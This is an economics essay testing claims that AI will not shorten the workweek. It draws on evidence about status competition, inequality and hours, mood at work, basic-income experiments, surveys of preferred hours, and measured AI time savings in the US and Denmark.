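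Still, the standard week can change faster than the elasticity implies. Between 1913 and 1929 the American full-time week fell by ten hours, to 48, a larger cut than going from 40 hours to 32. If output per hour had risen by half in those 16 years, an elasticity of 0.2 would have implied a fall only to about 54 hours.

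## Does competition with other people keep hours long?

Competition with other people probably does lengthen the workweek, but in the studies that measure it, the effect is small compared with the eight-hour difference between a 40-hour and a 32-hour week. Competition can also make people all work longer than they would like. Altman's third claim, that people compete over how they compare with others, therefore fits poorly with his fifth, that they will secretly be happy to be busy.

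### Two kinds of wanting more

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes answered the objection that human needs have no limit by dividing them into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have. Someone with pneumonia, for example, wants treatment even if the whole street is ill. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought absolute needs could soon be met, in the sense that people would rather spend their remaining energy on things other than making money. Relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general level of wealth. Here, "relative wants" is a little broader and covers any want whose satisfaction depends on how one compares with other people, including the wish not to fall behind.

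Altman's claim that wants grow with productive capacity could be about absolute or relative wants. The difference matters because extra work can satisfy an absolute want, but when someone works more to satisfy a relative want, such as getting ahead of a neighbor, the neighbor can cancel the gain by working more too.

Keynes's 15-hour week depended on people caring less about being better off than others. He expected them to come to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would still chase wealth, but the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. Altman, by contrast, admires people's endless wants.

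The American economist Thorstein Veblen had already explained why this competition might continue. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he argued that people spend largely to live up to a standard of decency, and that the rich set this standard for everyone below them. The rich of his day also had a great deal of free time, which others could have copied instead. But Bowles and Park (2005) explain in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* that Veblen thought spending was easier to show off in modern life, because strangers in a city can see a person's clothes but not how that person spends their free time.

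### Do wants rise as fast as income?

Surveys have long asked Americans how much income a family of four needs to get along in their community, and the answers give a rough test of Altman's second claim. *Varieties of the rat race* (Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck, 2022) reports that the average answer fell from 68% of the median income for such a family in 1950 to 53% in 1980. Incomes grew much faster than the amount people thought a family needed, and over the same three decades the average American worker's annual hours fell by about 200.

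After 1980 the trend reversed. The average answer has exceeded 70% of median income in recent years, and annual hours per worker rose until the early 2000s before leveling off. Behringer and colleagues suspect that people were trying to keep up with the rich, whose share of income was growing. More expensive housing, health care and college could also have raised the answers without any rivalry. Because "getting along" is a low standard, the question does not capture everything people want. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that wants always grow in proportion to income.

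### Do people compare pay more than time off?

Rivalry lengthens the workweek only if people care more about their rank in pay or possessions than about their rank in free time. If they competed just as keenly over long vacations, that rivalry would tend to shorten working hours, while rivalry over pay and possessions would tend to lengthen them.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in the 1990s with 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between imaginary worlds, such as one where you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000, and one where you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred to be poorer but ahead of everyone else. They asked similar questions about intelligence, attractiveness, praise from a supervisor and vacation time, and people cared least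 about relative standing when it came to vacation. Most would rather have four weeks off while others had eight than two weeks while others had one.

Later surveys mostly agree, though the contrast is not always so sharp. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that Fredrik Carlsson and two colleagues surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that relative standing mattered a lot for income and cars but not for leisure. In *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), Francisco Alpizar, Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman also found that people cared more about rank for houses and cars than for vacations. But people did care how their vacations compared with other people's, and they also cared about the absolute quality of their cars and homes.

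All of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, so nobody in the Harvard survey actually had to give up $50,000 to earn more than a colleague. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a critique of such surveys, argues that the answers depend on how researchers set up the questions, and that people's actual choices show they care more about real income than rank. The surveys are evidence that people compare pay more than free time, but they are weaker evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice to come out ahead.

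### Do people in unequal countries work longer?

Bowles and Park turned Veblen's idea into a model of working hours. People in it dislike work and get satisfaction from what they consume, minus a fraction *v* of what a richer group consumes. In the simplest version, everyone below the rich works

*h* = *h*₀ + *v* × (*w*ᵣ / *w*) × *h*ᵣ

hours, where *h*₀ is the week they would choose if they never compared themselves with anyone, *w*ᵣ / *w* is the hourly pay of the rich divided by their own, and *h*ᵣ is the hours the rich work. Suppose everyone would choose 35 hours without comparisons, *v* is 0.05, and the rich earn twice as much per hour. The others then work 38.5 hours. If the pay of the rich rises to four times theirs, they work 42.

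In this model, only the ratio between the two wages matters. If AI doubled everyone's hourly pay, nobody would work less, which is close to what Altman expects. If it raised pay mainly at the top, everyone else would work more. But the model assumes that the income and substitution effects cancel exactly, and Boppart and Krusell's long-run data suggest that the income effect is slightly stronger.

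Bowles and Park tested this idea with data on annual hours in ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998. Their main measure of inequality was the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to median pay. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, changes common to all of them, wages, unemployment, union membership and women's share of employment. When the pay ratio was one standard deviation higher, people worked 3.4% longer, or about 1.4 hours on a 40-hour week. Two other measures of inequality gave increases of 2.2% and 1.8%. If the main estimate is taken literally, inequality accounted for 59% of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992.

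Linda Bell and Richard Freeman had earlier proposed another explanation, that people work longer where pay is very unequal because a promotion is worth more there. Someone could stay late for a $30,000 raise without caring what the neighbors own. Bowles and Park reply that pay gaps between industries also go with longer hours, even though working longer in one industry doesn't win a promotion in another. They also cite a study in which American wives were more likely to be employed where men's incomes were more unequal. But some of those wives may have worked because they needed the money, and Bowles and Park admit that their objections are "far from decisive".

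Newer studies find the same link in more countries. Behringer and colleagues examined 17 European countries and the United States from 1983 to 2019. When the top 1%'s share of income rose by ten percentage points, which is a very large change, hours were 1.7% longer, or about 40 minutes on a 40-hour week. They say their method cannot clearly establish cause. Scandinavia only partly fits this pattern. Its workers have short hours and fairly equal incomes, but hours per working-age adult are relatively long because so many women there have jobs.

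In *Rising Income Inequality and Longer Work Hours* (2025), Wenxuan Liu, Nicolas Sommet and Hongfei Du studied income inequality and working hours in 69 countries between 1960 and 2019. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. A rise of 0.1 went with 60 more hours of work a year, a little over an hour a week. Dolan (2026), in *Rising income inequality predicts longer work hours globally, new research finds*, describes a second part of the study, which followed 33,083 Americans between 1968 and 2021. They worked about 53 more hours a year on average as inequality in their state rose by 0.1. The link was strongest for people with low incomes, while men worked slightly less.

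That last result complicates Veblen's explanation, since low earners may work more because they are short of money, and the researchers had no data on envy or status anxiety to separate the two motives. Behringer and colleagues think instead that high earners account for most of the long hours in unequal countries. In their data, Americans in the lowest tenth of wages work about 27 hours a week and those in the highest tenth about 38, while Swedes work around 30 at every level. Both studies link inequality to long hours, but they differ on which earners work the longer hours.

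None of these studies can measure rivalry that is equally strong everywhere. People in a perfectly equal country might still compete with their neighbors, so the total effect could be larger than an hour or so a week. Even so, rivalry did not prevent the long fall in hours before 1950.

### Long hours as a signal

The most detailed evidence that workers compete on hours comes from American law firms. Junior lawyers, called associates, compete for a few well-paid partnerships, and those who fail usually have to leave. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, argue that this makes everyone work inefficiently long hours. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains if new partners like to work very hard. They cannot see how hard an associate will work after promotion, so they look at billable hours, the time an associate charges to clients. Associates who would prefer a shorter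 day then work long hours to look as if they like hard work, and those who do like it have to work even longer to stand out.

Landers and colleagues surveyed lawyers at two large firms. *Rat Race* (Bleakley, 1997), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that partners said they valued the quality of an associate's work most and willingness to work hard next. But about a third of partners also considered hours a very important sign of quality. Associates thought hours were the most important factor in promotion. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2006) reports that the associates wanted to work less even if it meant a lower income.

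Little seems to have changed since. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that firms typically require 1,800 to 2,000 billable hours a year and often pay bonuses for exceeding the target. In an online survey for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84% of associates said they would accept less pay for a lower requirement. The most popular cut was 20%, equivalent to a four-day week. The magazine called its survey unscientific, and unhappy associates were probably more likely to respond. But WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reports that in a 2024 survey of more than 500 Generation Z associates, over half also said they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours.

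Rosenthal and Strange looked for the same race outside law firms, using the 1990 US census. They counted people of similar age who worked nearby as rivals, and in one version included only those who also earned similar wages. Where getting ahead paid well, professionals in their thirties worked longer if they had many rivals. In cities such as New York and Chicago, this added at least a standard workweek per year. Where getting ahead brought no reward, more rivals meant shorter hours. Workers without a college degree also worked less in areas where many people shared their occupation, perhaps because there were more people to share the work. Competition for promotion therefore looks like a good explanation for long hours among young professionals, but a poor one for workers without a college degree.

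China does not fit the competition explanation either. Its "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, is notorious in the technology industry. But Ouyang (2026) used surveys of 36,282 non-farm workers between 2006 and 2023 and found that overwork remained concentrated among manual, service and self-employed workers. Workers also did not benefit financially from overwork, which makes it hard to explain as a contest for the best jobs.

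### Why both choose 40 hours

Competition can trap people in long hours, as in this small example. Ana and Ben work for the same company and want the same promotion. Each can work 32 or 40 hours a week. The points in the table show how well off each of them is overall, counting pay, prospects and free time. Ana's points come first.

| | Ben works 32 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works 32 hours** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
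| **Ana works 40 hours** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben works 32 hours, Ana gets 3 points for working 32 and 4 for working 40. If Ben works 40, she gets 1 point for working 32 and 2 for working 40. So she does better working 40 hours whatever he does, and the same is true for Ben. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both work 40 hours and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both worked 32.

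Ana and Ben's timesheets don't show whether they like a 40-hour week. Asking Ana whether she wants to cut her hours might not help either, because if she assumes that Ben will carry on as before, she will sensibly say no. Bowles and Park cite surveys in which most employees preferred their current hours and pay to less of both. Those employees may be content, or they may be assuming, like Ana, that their rivals won't cut back. The associates in the ABA Journal survey answered a more useful question, since a lower billable-hour requirement would presumably apply to their rivals too.

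If competition explains long hours, Altman's claim that people are secretly happy working them needs separate evidence. The hours alone would not show whether people enjoy them or are miserable. Ana might love her job and still be slightly better off with Fridays free.

Doubling both workers' productivity would not by itself end their competition. Only one of them could get the promotion, so each would still have a reason to work on Friday. On this point, the example supports Altman's forecast.

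### Would a shared limit leave everyone better off?

A rule that stopped both Ana and Ben from working more than 32 hours would raise each from 2 points to 3. A promise to each other would be less reliable, since either could gain a point by breaking it. The basic argument for a shared limit on hours is that it can give people something they want but cannot get by acting alone.

The argument depends heavily on the numbers, though. Suppose Ana and Ben develop medicines, and working 40 hours lets them finish a drug sooner. If their share of the benefit raises the payoff when both work 40 hours from 2 points each to 3.5, they will still choose 40 hours, but a limit would now leave each of them half a point worse off. Even with the original numbers, patients might lose more from a late drug than Ana and Ben gain from a free Friday. Altman said that competition drives the economy, and competition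 between two workers can produce things that other people value.

New wants can also be absolute. A better cancer treatment is worth having even if everyone else gets it too, and people might willingly work longer to pay for it. Bowles and Park's model largely leaves this out, because only richer people's consumption lengthens anyone's workweek in it.

A limit also applies to people who want more hours for reasons other than rivalry. Someone paying off a debt or sending money to relatives may need the pay from the last eight hours. If a third colleague, Carla, gets 3 points from a 40-hour week and 2 from a 32-hour week whatever the others do, the rule makes Ana and Ben better off and Carla worse off. They could compensate her, or the rule could allow exceptions, but if long hours still lead to promotions, Ana and Ben will want exceptions too.

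Bowles and Park suggest targeting the people whose spending others copy. In their model, the spending of the rich makes everyone below them work longer, while nobody copies the spending of the poorest. In the earlier example, the rich worked 35 hours and the others 38.5. If there are five other workers for each rich one, total well-being is highest when the rich work about 23 hours and the others about 37. The rich would be worse off with those hours, but a small enough cut would do them almost no harm, because the last hour they work is barely worth it to them. The others could compensate them for that cut and still be better off, provided the rich spent the money on something inconspicuous.

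Taxes could have a similar effect without setting anyone's hours. Bowles and Park favor taxing the consumption of the rich more heavily than other people's. The economist Robert Frank, in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, proposes a tax modeled on the charges that factories pay for pollution. Under either scheme, people could still work 60 hours a week, but they would keep less of the advantage it gave them over their neighbors.

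### Rivalry between firms

Workers might face long hours even if none cared about status or promotion, because their employers compete too. Suppose two firms have expensive offices and equipment, and one moves to a 32-hour week at full pay. Unless its staff make up the lost output, its costs per unit rise, and customers may move to the firm that still works 40 hours. Altman talked about a different mechanism, people comparing themselves with one another.

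Firms also compete for staff, which can shorten the week. If many workers value a free Friday more than the pay they would lose, an employer can offer one and hire good people for less money. But the law-firm study suggests why employers hesitate. A firm that advertises short hours may attract the applicants who least want to work hard, and it cannot easily tell them apart from the rest.

A firm can end a promotion race among its own employees by judging them on results or by capping their hours. It cannot cap the hours of a competitor's employees, so ending a race between firms takes an industry-wide agreement or a law. According to a 2012 study by Oh, Park and Bowles, the desire to copy the rich makes employees want longer hours, but a profit-maximizing employer may set hours longer still. Employees then work more than even that desire would lead them to choose, and may turn to unions or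 governments for help. Behringer and colleagues found that hours were shorter in countries where unions and employers bargain centrally, although those countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

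## Do people enjoy working, and would they choose fewer hours?

People are in a worse mood while working than during almost anything else, yet they become much less satisfied with life when they lose a job. How many hours they would choose depends on where they live and what happens to their pay. Most full-time workers in Germany would give up some income for a shorter week, while in the United States more full-time workers want longer hours than want shorter ones.

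Altman's fourth and fifth claims are that people want to be useful and that they will secretly be happy to be busy. Mood at work, satisfaction with having a job and preferred hours are all relevant to these claims, but some may support them while others don't. For example, a nurse might dread Monday's shift, be proud of nursing, and want to work only three days a week.

### Mood during the working day

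Altman expects people to complain about their jobs while being secretly happy, so asking them whether they like their jobs is a poor test of his prediction. Psychologists use a better method, asking people how they felt at particular moments and comparing the answers for different activities.

In 2004 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 employed women to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. On a scale from 0 to 6 for positive feelings, sex scored highest with an average of 5.10, followed by socializing with 4.59 and relaxing with 4.42 (Washington Times, 2004). Working scored 3.62, just below housework, and only commuting scored lower. Work also produced the most negative feelings of any activity. The women particularly disliked time with their boss but rated time with other colleagues much higher.

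Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used a much larger sample and did not rely on memory. Their data came from Mappiness, a British phone app that signaled users at random times and asked how happy and how relaxed they felt. It asked what they were doing only afterward, so users were not rating their jobs. Between August 2010 and September 2011, nearly 21,000 employed people gave 1.3 million responses.

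Bryson and MacKerron found that working ranked 39th of 40 activities for happiness, ahead of only being sick in bed. They compared each person with the same person at other times, and adjusted for anything else the person was doing at that moment. The table shows the change in mood associated with some of the activities, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Activity | Happiness | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
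| Making love | +14.2 | +12.3 |
| Socializing | +6.4 | +5.2 |
| Watching TV or a film | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Housework | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Traveling or commuting | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Waiting or queueing | −3.5 | −5.4 |
| Working | −5.4 | −9.3 |
| Sick in bed | −20.4 | −14.5 |

Before adjustment for other activities, employed users rated their happiness at about 69 out of 100 when they were not working and 61 when they were. They were clearly less happy while working, but 61 is still above the midpoint of the scale, as is the score of 3.62 out of 6.

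The drop in happiness was less than half as large for people working at home as for people at their workplace, and people who were chatting while they worked were about as happy as when they were not working. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, the drop shrank from about eight points to less than one. Stress may therefore explain most of it, but this comparison can't prove that, because happiness and relaxation tend to rise and fall together anyway.

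Mappiness users were young, and their typical household income was about twice the British figure. The drop in happiness during work was about the same across most income groups and roughly three points smaller in households with less than £12,000 a year. This gives little support to Bryson and MacKerron's suspicion that poorer people, who tend to have worse jobs, would feel even worse at work. The drop may be smaller for poorer people because they value the pay more or enjoy their free time less. The researchers did not record how monotonous anyone's job was, so they could not test Thubron's objection that Altman forgets people in dull work.

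If Altman means that people are happier working than they would be doing something else, both studies are evidence against his claim. He could still be right that people find having nothing to do worse than working.

### Is it worse to be idle?

The experiments that best support Altman are in *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010), by Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang, who argue that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy.

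In one experiment, 98 students put away their belongings, filled in a questionnaire and then had 15 minutes until the next one. They could hand in the first questionnaire just outside the room and then wait, or deliver it to a place that was a 12-to-15-minute round trip on foot. They got a piece of chocolate either way. Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) reports that only 32% of the students walked when both places offered the same chocolate. When one place offered milk chocolate and the other dark, 59% walked, even though the researchers swapped which place had which kind for half the students. The walkers later reported having felt happier than the students who waited.

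The walkers might have been more cheerful people to begin with, so the researchers repeated the experiment without giving students a choice. Those they sent on the long walk were again happier. *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* (Jarrett, 2010) describes another version, in which students could spend the 15 minutes taking a bracelet apart and rebuilding it. Most sat idle if they could only restore the original design, but they tended to do the task if they could make a different, equally attractive bracelet.

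People chose to do nothing but were happier when someone made them do something, which is quite close to Altman's fifth claim. A job gives people a reason to be busy every morning, and some might lack direction without it. Hsee and colleagues suggested that governments could make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges.

But the alternative to walking was 15 minutes in a corridor without a phone or a book, and few people would spend a free Friday like that. The walk was also short, unpaid and unsupervised, so the experiment supports being active rather than being at work. Gardening also keeps people busy, and Mappiness users were much happier gardening than working.

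A more realistic test is whether people with a lot of free time are less satisfied with their lives. *Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) examined two large American surveys. The first covered 13,639 workers between 1992 and 2008, who averaged 1.8 hours of free time on working days. Their satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours, then leveled off with no significant decline, though only 3.5% of the workers had more than five free hours.

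The second survey included people without jobs. The 21,736 Americans surveyed in 2012 and 2013 described everything they had done the previous day and rated their lives from 0 to 10. Satisfaction was highest among people with two to five hours of free time that day and lower among those with more. The pattern held for both workers and non-workers, and it remained when the unemployed or people over the usual retirement age were excluded.

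The decline in satisfaction appeared only for free time spent alone or on activities most people consider unproductive, such as watching TV. People who spent more time socializing were more satisfied, with no sign of an upper limit, and free time spent on hobbies or exercise was not linked to lower satisfaction. From two further experiments, in which people imagined having different amounts of free time, Sharif and colleagues concluded that too little causes stress and too much can leave people feeling unproductive.

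The decline is also tiny. Above about three and a half hours a day, each extra hour of free time went with a rating 0.04 points lower on the ten-point ladder, and free time explained only 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Cutting a 40-hour week to Altman's four hours would free about five hours a day. If all of that became leisure and the link were causal, satisfaction would fall by about 0.2 points. Cutting the week to 32 hours would lower it by about 0.05 points at most. The link may not be causal, because illness, for example, can both increase free time and reduce satisfaction.

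These results fit Altman's fourth claim quite well. People seem to want to feel useful. But hobbies, exercise and friends, which don't require a job, also helped.

### What people lose with a job

Having a job makes people considerably more satisfied with their lives, even though they are less happy while working. Bryson and MacKerron summarize earlier research which found that unemployment sharply reduced well-being. People get used to most changes in their circumstances, but the unemployed did not recover until their unemployment ended.

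Measures of how people feel hour by hour give a different result. Bryson and MacKerron cite a study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, who found that unemployed people were sadder but made up for it over the day by spending more time on things they enjoyed. Someone without a job can therefore have days about as pleasant as a worker's and still be far less satisfied with life. One likely reason is that people consider purpose and meaning when they judge their lives as a whole, and a pleasant afternoon in front of the TV may lack both.

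The most charitable reading of "secretly happy" is probably that people may complain during the week and still be glad, looking back, that they have work to do. That would explain why Altman's impression differs from the findings of the mood studies.

But losing a job is very different from working one day less a week. An unemployed person loses their wages, colleagues and routine, usually not by choice. An employee who moves to a four-day week keeps all of these, at least if their pay stays the same.

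In 2019 Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a large British survey that questions the same people year after year to study how much paid work people need for the mental-health benefit. They found that people who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less had a lower risk of mental-health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit, and even Keynes's 15-hour week would be nearly twice as long as eight hours.

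Pay for eight hours of work a week will not cover most people's rent. People who take such small jobs may have a partner's income or a pension to live on, and may differ from full-time workers in other ways too. Still, if the benefit of having a job comes mostly from the first day of work each week, that benefit is not a reason to work a fifth day.

### What people do when they get extra money

People's choices are in some ways better evidence than their feelings. Economists use lottery prizes to isolate the income effect, because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. Winners tend to work less. In a recent American study by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, roughly half of the response came from changes in whether people worked at all. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) note that several lottery studies are small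 or come from countries with very different welfare systems, and that lottery players may be unusually fond of risk.

Vivalt and colleagues studied an experiment by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a randomly chosen control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they applied. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%.

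The people who got $1,000 worked one to two hours less per week than the control group, or roughly 5% less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Not counting the payments, recipients earned about $1,800 less a year.

Few recipients seem to have used the money to shorten their workweek. Most of the fall in hours came from people who did not have a job at all, and the share of recipients in work was about four percentage points lower than in the control group. Low-paid jobs often come with fixed hours, and someone whose employer offers only a 40-hour week can't choose to work 35. Before the payments began, 44% of employed participants said they would prefer to work either more or less than they did.

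The participants also kept time diaries on a phone app. They spent most of the time they gained by working less on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This counts slightly against Altman's view that people want to be useful to each other, though it would be unreasonable to expect much from an extra hour or two a week. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second it was back at the control group's level, even though their working hours kept falling relative to the control group's.

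A temporary payment is a weak test of how people would live if they were permanently richer. Anyone who quits has to find another job when the money stops, and recipients searched more for work in the final year. A permanent $1,000 a month would probably reduce hours more. But recipients saved little of the money, which suggests that many did not plan far beyond the current month.

In the experiment's surveys, an extra $950 a month reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week. If the effect grew in proportion to the payment, reducing work by eight hours a week would take around $5,800 a month, more than twice the average household's original income. This calculation is very crude, but it makes it hard to argue that people are desperate to stop working and lack only the money. If people gained from AI through higher hourly pay instead of cash payments, the substitution effect would offset part of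 the fall in hours.

Other American experiments had more favorable results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute review of 30 randomized trials that measured employment, found that the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), which argues for such payments, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs.

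The memo combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many of the pilots paid much less than the $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's experiment, or ended sooner. Employment is also a different measure from weekly hours. OpenResearch's experiment is more useful evidence about the workweek, and it found a real but modest wish for more free time.

### How many hours do people want?

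When surveys ask people how many hours they want to work, the answers depend on what the question says about pay. It is easy to say yes to Fridays off if pay stays the same. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) instead asked about preferred hours if income rose or fell with hours. Under that condition, a worker who cut a 40-hour week to 32 would lose a fifth of their pay.

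| Full-time employees | Want fewer hours | Want more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | More than two-thirds | Fewer than one in ten |
| Britain, 2008 | About 35% | Few |
| United States, 2024 | Just over 20% | Over 40% |

The average German full-timer worked about 43 hours a week and wanted 37.5, while the average American worked about 42 and wanted nearly 45. The three surveys worded the question differently. Germans gave a number of hours, while British and American respondents first chose between fewer, more and the same, which may have made it easier to say "the same". But that can't explain why so many Americans wanted more hours. American surveys from 1985 and 2001 also found that more people wanted longer hours than shorter ones.

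*Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that American workers appear to want more hours than they have. Instead of surveying workers, the researchers inferred which employers people prefer from their moves between jobs, then compared those preferences with the hours each employer requires.

The German result is less certain than it looks, because a large official survey, the Mikrozensus, gives a very different one. Jarosch and colleagues think this is because people answer the Mikrozensus according to what is feasible in their current job, not what they would like. In another survey, of 2,000 German employees, half wanted shorter hours, but only 34% would accept lower earnings in return for more vacation. Many Germans clearly want to work less, but perhaps fewer than the two-thirds who say so when the loss of pay is hypothetical.

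How much less people want to work varies widely by job and income. In Germany, people who took home about €5,000 a month wanted to cut more than eight hours a week, while those who took home €1,000 wanted to cut three or four. The main reason is that high earners work longer. Germans who worked 50 hours or more wanted to cut at least ten, but people with high and low *hourly* pay wanted fairly similar cuts. White-collar workers wanted a bigger cut than blue-collar workers, and women wanted a bigger cut than men. In Britain, people with higher incomes were also more likely to want shorter hours.

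So the strongest demand for shorter hours comes from people like the associates at law firms, who work long weeks and can afford to lose some pay. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Thubron's objection to Altman. People in monotonous jobs may like their work less, but those who are also badly paid can't easily give up the money. Thubron, however, asked about fewer hours for the same pay, and they would probably answer that question differently.

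Jarosch and colleagues used the German answers to estimate the best legal limit on the workweek at 37 hours. In their revised version, they put the benefit to workers at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, slightly less than they first calculated. Even a 32-hour limit would leave German workers slightly better off than the present 48-hour limit. But when they counted lower profits and tax revenue, and assumed that people do not become more productive when they work less, they found that any limit below 43 hours would do slightly more harm than good. They doubt that a tighter limit would help Americans at all.

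### Does liking work mean wanting five days of it?

People can enjoy their jobs and still want to work fewer hours. Someone might enjoy a job for 25 hours a week and be tired of it by the thirtieth. Most questions about whether people like their work don't capture this because they cover the job as a whole. The length of the week depends on whether people would rather work the last few hours or have the time off.

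In a 2018 survey, Schawbel asked 3,000 employees in eight countries how many days a week they would work if their pay stayed the same regardless. Of those surveyed, 34% chose four days, 28% chose five, and only 4% chose not to work at all.

Only 4% chose not to work at all, even with the same pay, which is good evidence for Altman's fourth claim. The 28% who chose five days also support it, since they turned down a free day off. But a larger group chose four days, so people can want to be useful and still prefer a shorter week. The published figures are not broken down by job or income, so they do not show whether the five-day group has more interesting work. Some people may also have struggled to take seriously an offer of full pay for no work.

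Mappiness users provide a little evidence about the hours a shorter week would remove. Working lowered their happiness by about five points during normal weekday hours and by about eight on weekday evenings and at weekends, perhaps because evening and weekend work took time from family and friends. A free Friday would replace normal weekday hours, so the five-point drop is the better guide. It still means that most people would probably enjoy the day off more than working, even if they spent much of it on housework.

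Americans often ask for more hours, but probably more for the money than out of love for work. The surveys offered extra pay for each extra hour, so someone who hates their job but is behind on the rent would also ask for more. Others may want to keep up with colleagues who work long hours. The survey answers support Altman's forecast that the workweek will stay long, but they are poor evidence that people will be happy about it.

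The income effect could also make people want shorter hours as their pay rises, but the German survey supports Altman on this point. Germany became considerably richer between 1985 and 2021, but the hours its full-time workers said they wanted showed no clear trend.

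## Has AI shortened anyone's working hours so far?

AI has saved many people time on particular tasks, but there is little evidence that it has shortened their workweek. American users say it saves them about two hours a week. In Denmark, where researchers could check official records, chatbot users still had the same paid hours two years after ChatGPT came out, and most spent the time they saved on other work. Some workers elsewhere seem to spend part of the saved time on breaks at work, and at least one small company has given everyone Fridays off.

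### How much time do people say AI saves?

Time savings are the hours that workers report, or studies measure, AI removing from a task. Epoch AI, a research group, asked workers in 2026 about ten common work tasks. They reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it, so they often saved no time even when AI did nearly everything. They may not have done some of those tasks without AI, and 20% of respondents said AI now handles something they used to hand to a coworker or contractor, in which case that other person saves the time.

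The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 online. They ask people who used any generative AI tool for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In November 2024, users saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). About a fifth said they saved four hours or more, and a third said they saved an hour or less. The economists later revised some of their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions.

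Across all workers, including those who don't use it, generative AI saved 1.4% of working hours in late 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the saving had reached 2.2%, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. A four-day week would need a saving of 20%, roughly nine times as much.

Most of the increase seems to have come from more people using AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used it for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.2% by that share gives a saving of about 5.5% per user, almost the same as in late 2024, although the tools had improved greatly. Newer users may have jobs in which AI helps less. The survey's highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so it may also miss part of the gain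 for anyone who now saves a whole day. In computer and mathematical occupations, time savings rose from 2.6% of all hours in late 2024 to about 3.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED.

A U.S. Census Bureau survey had similar results in March 2026. A quarter of those who had used AI at work in the previous week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said it saved them one to two hours (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

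People are more enthusiastic when asked about productivity in general. In May 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 65% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works. (Tech.co's *Study* gives the second figure as 12%, from another Gallup report.) In late 2025, nearly half of employees said they never used AI, according to The HR Digest, and by August 2026 only 53% used it even a few times a year. Gallup's productivity question also does not measure hours, so someone who writes twice as many reports in 40 hours would count as more productive despite having no more free time.

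### Did AI users' paid hours fall?

The best evidence on paid hours comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. That round covered all AI chatbots, including custom ones that employers provide.

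Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024. They compared the change in users' hours after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change in similar non-users' hours. They found no effect on hours or pay, and could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. For hours, 2% is about 45 minutes of a standard 37-hour Danish week.

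That limit is less impressive compared with the time AI saved. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3%. If employers had cut paid hours by the full amount saved, the records should have shown it, but the researchers could not have detected a cut half that size.

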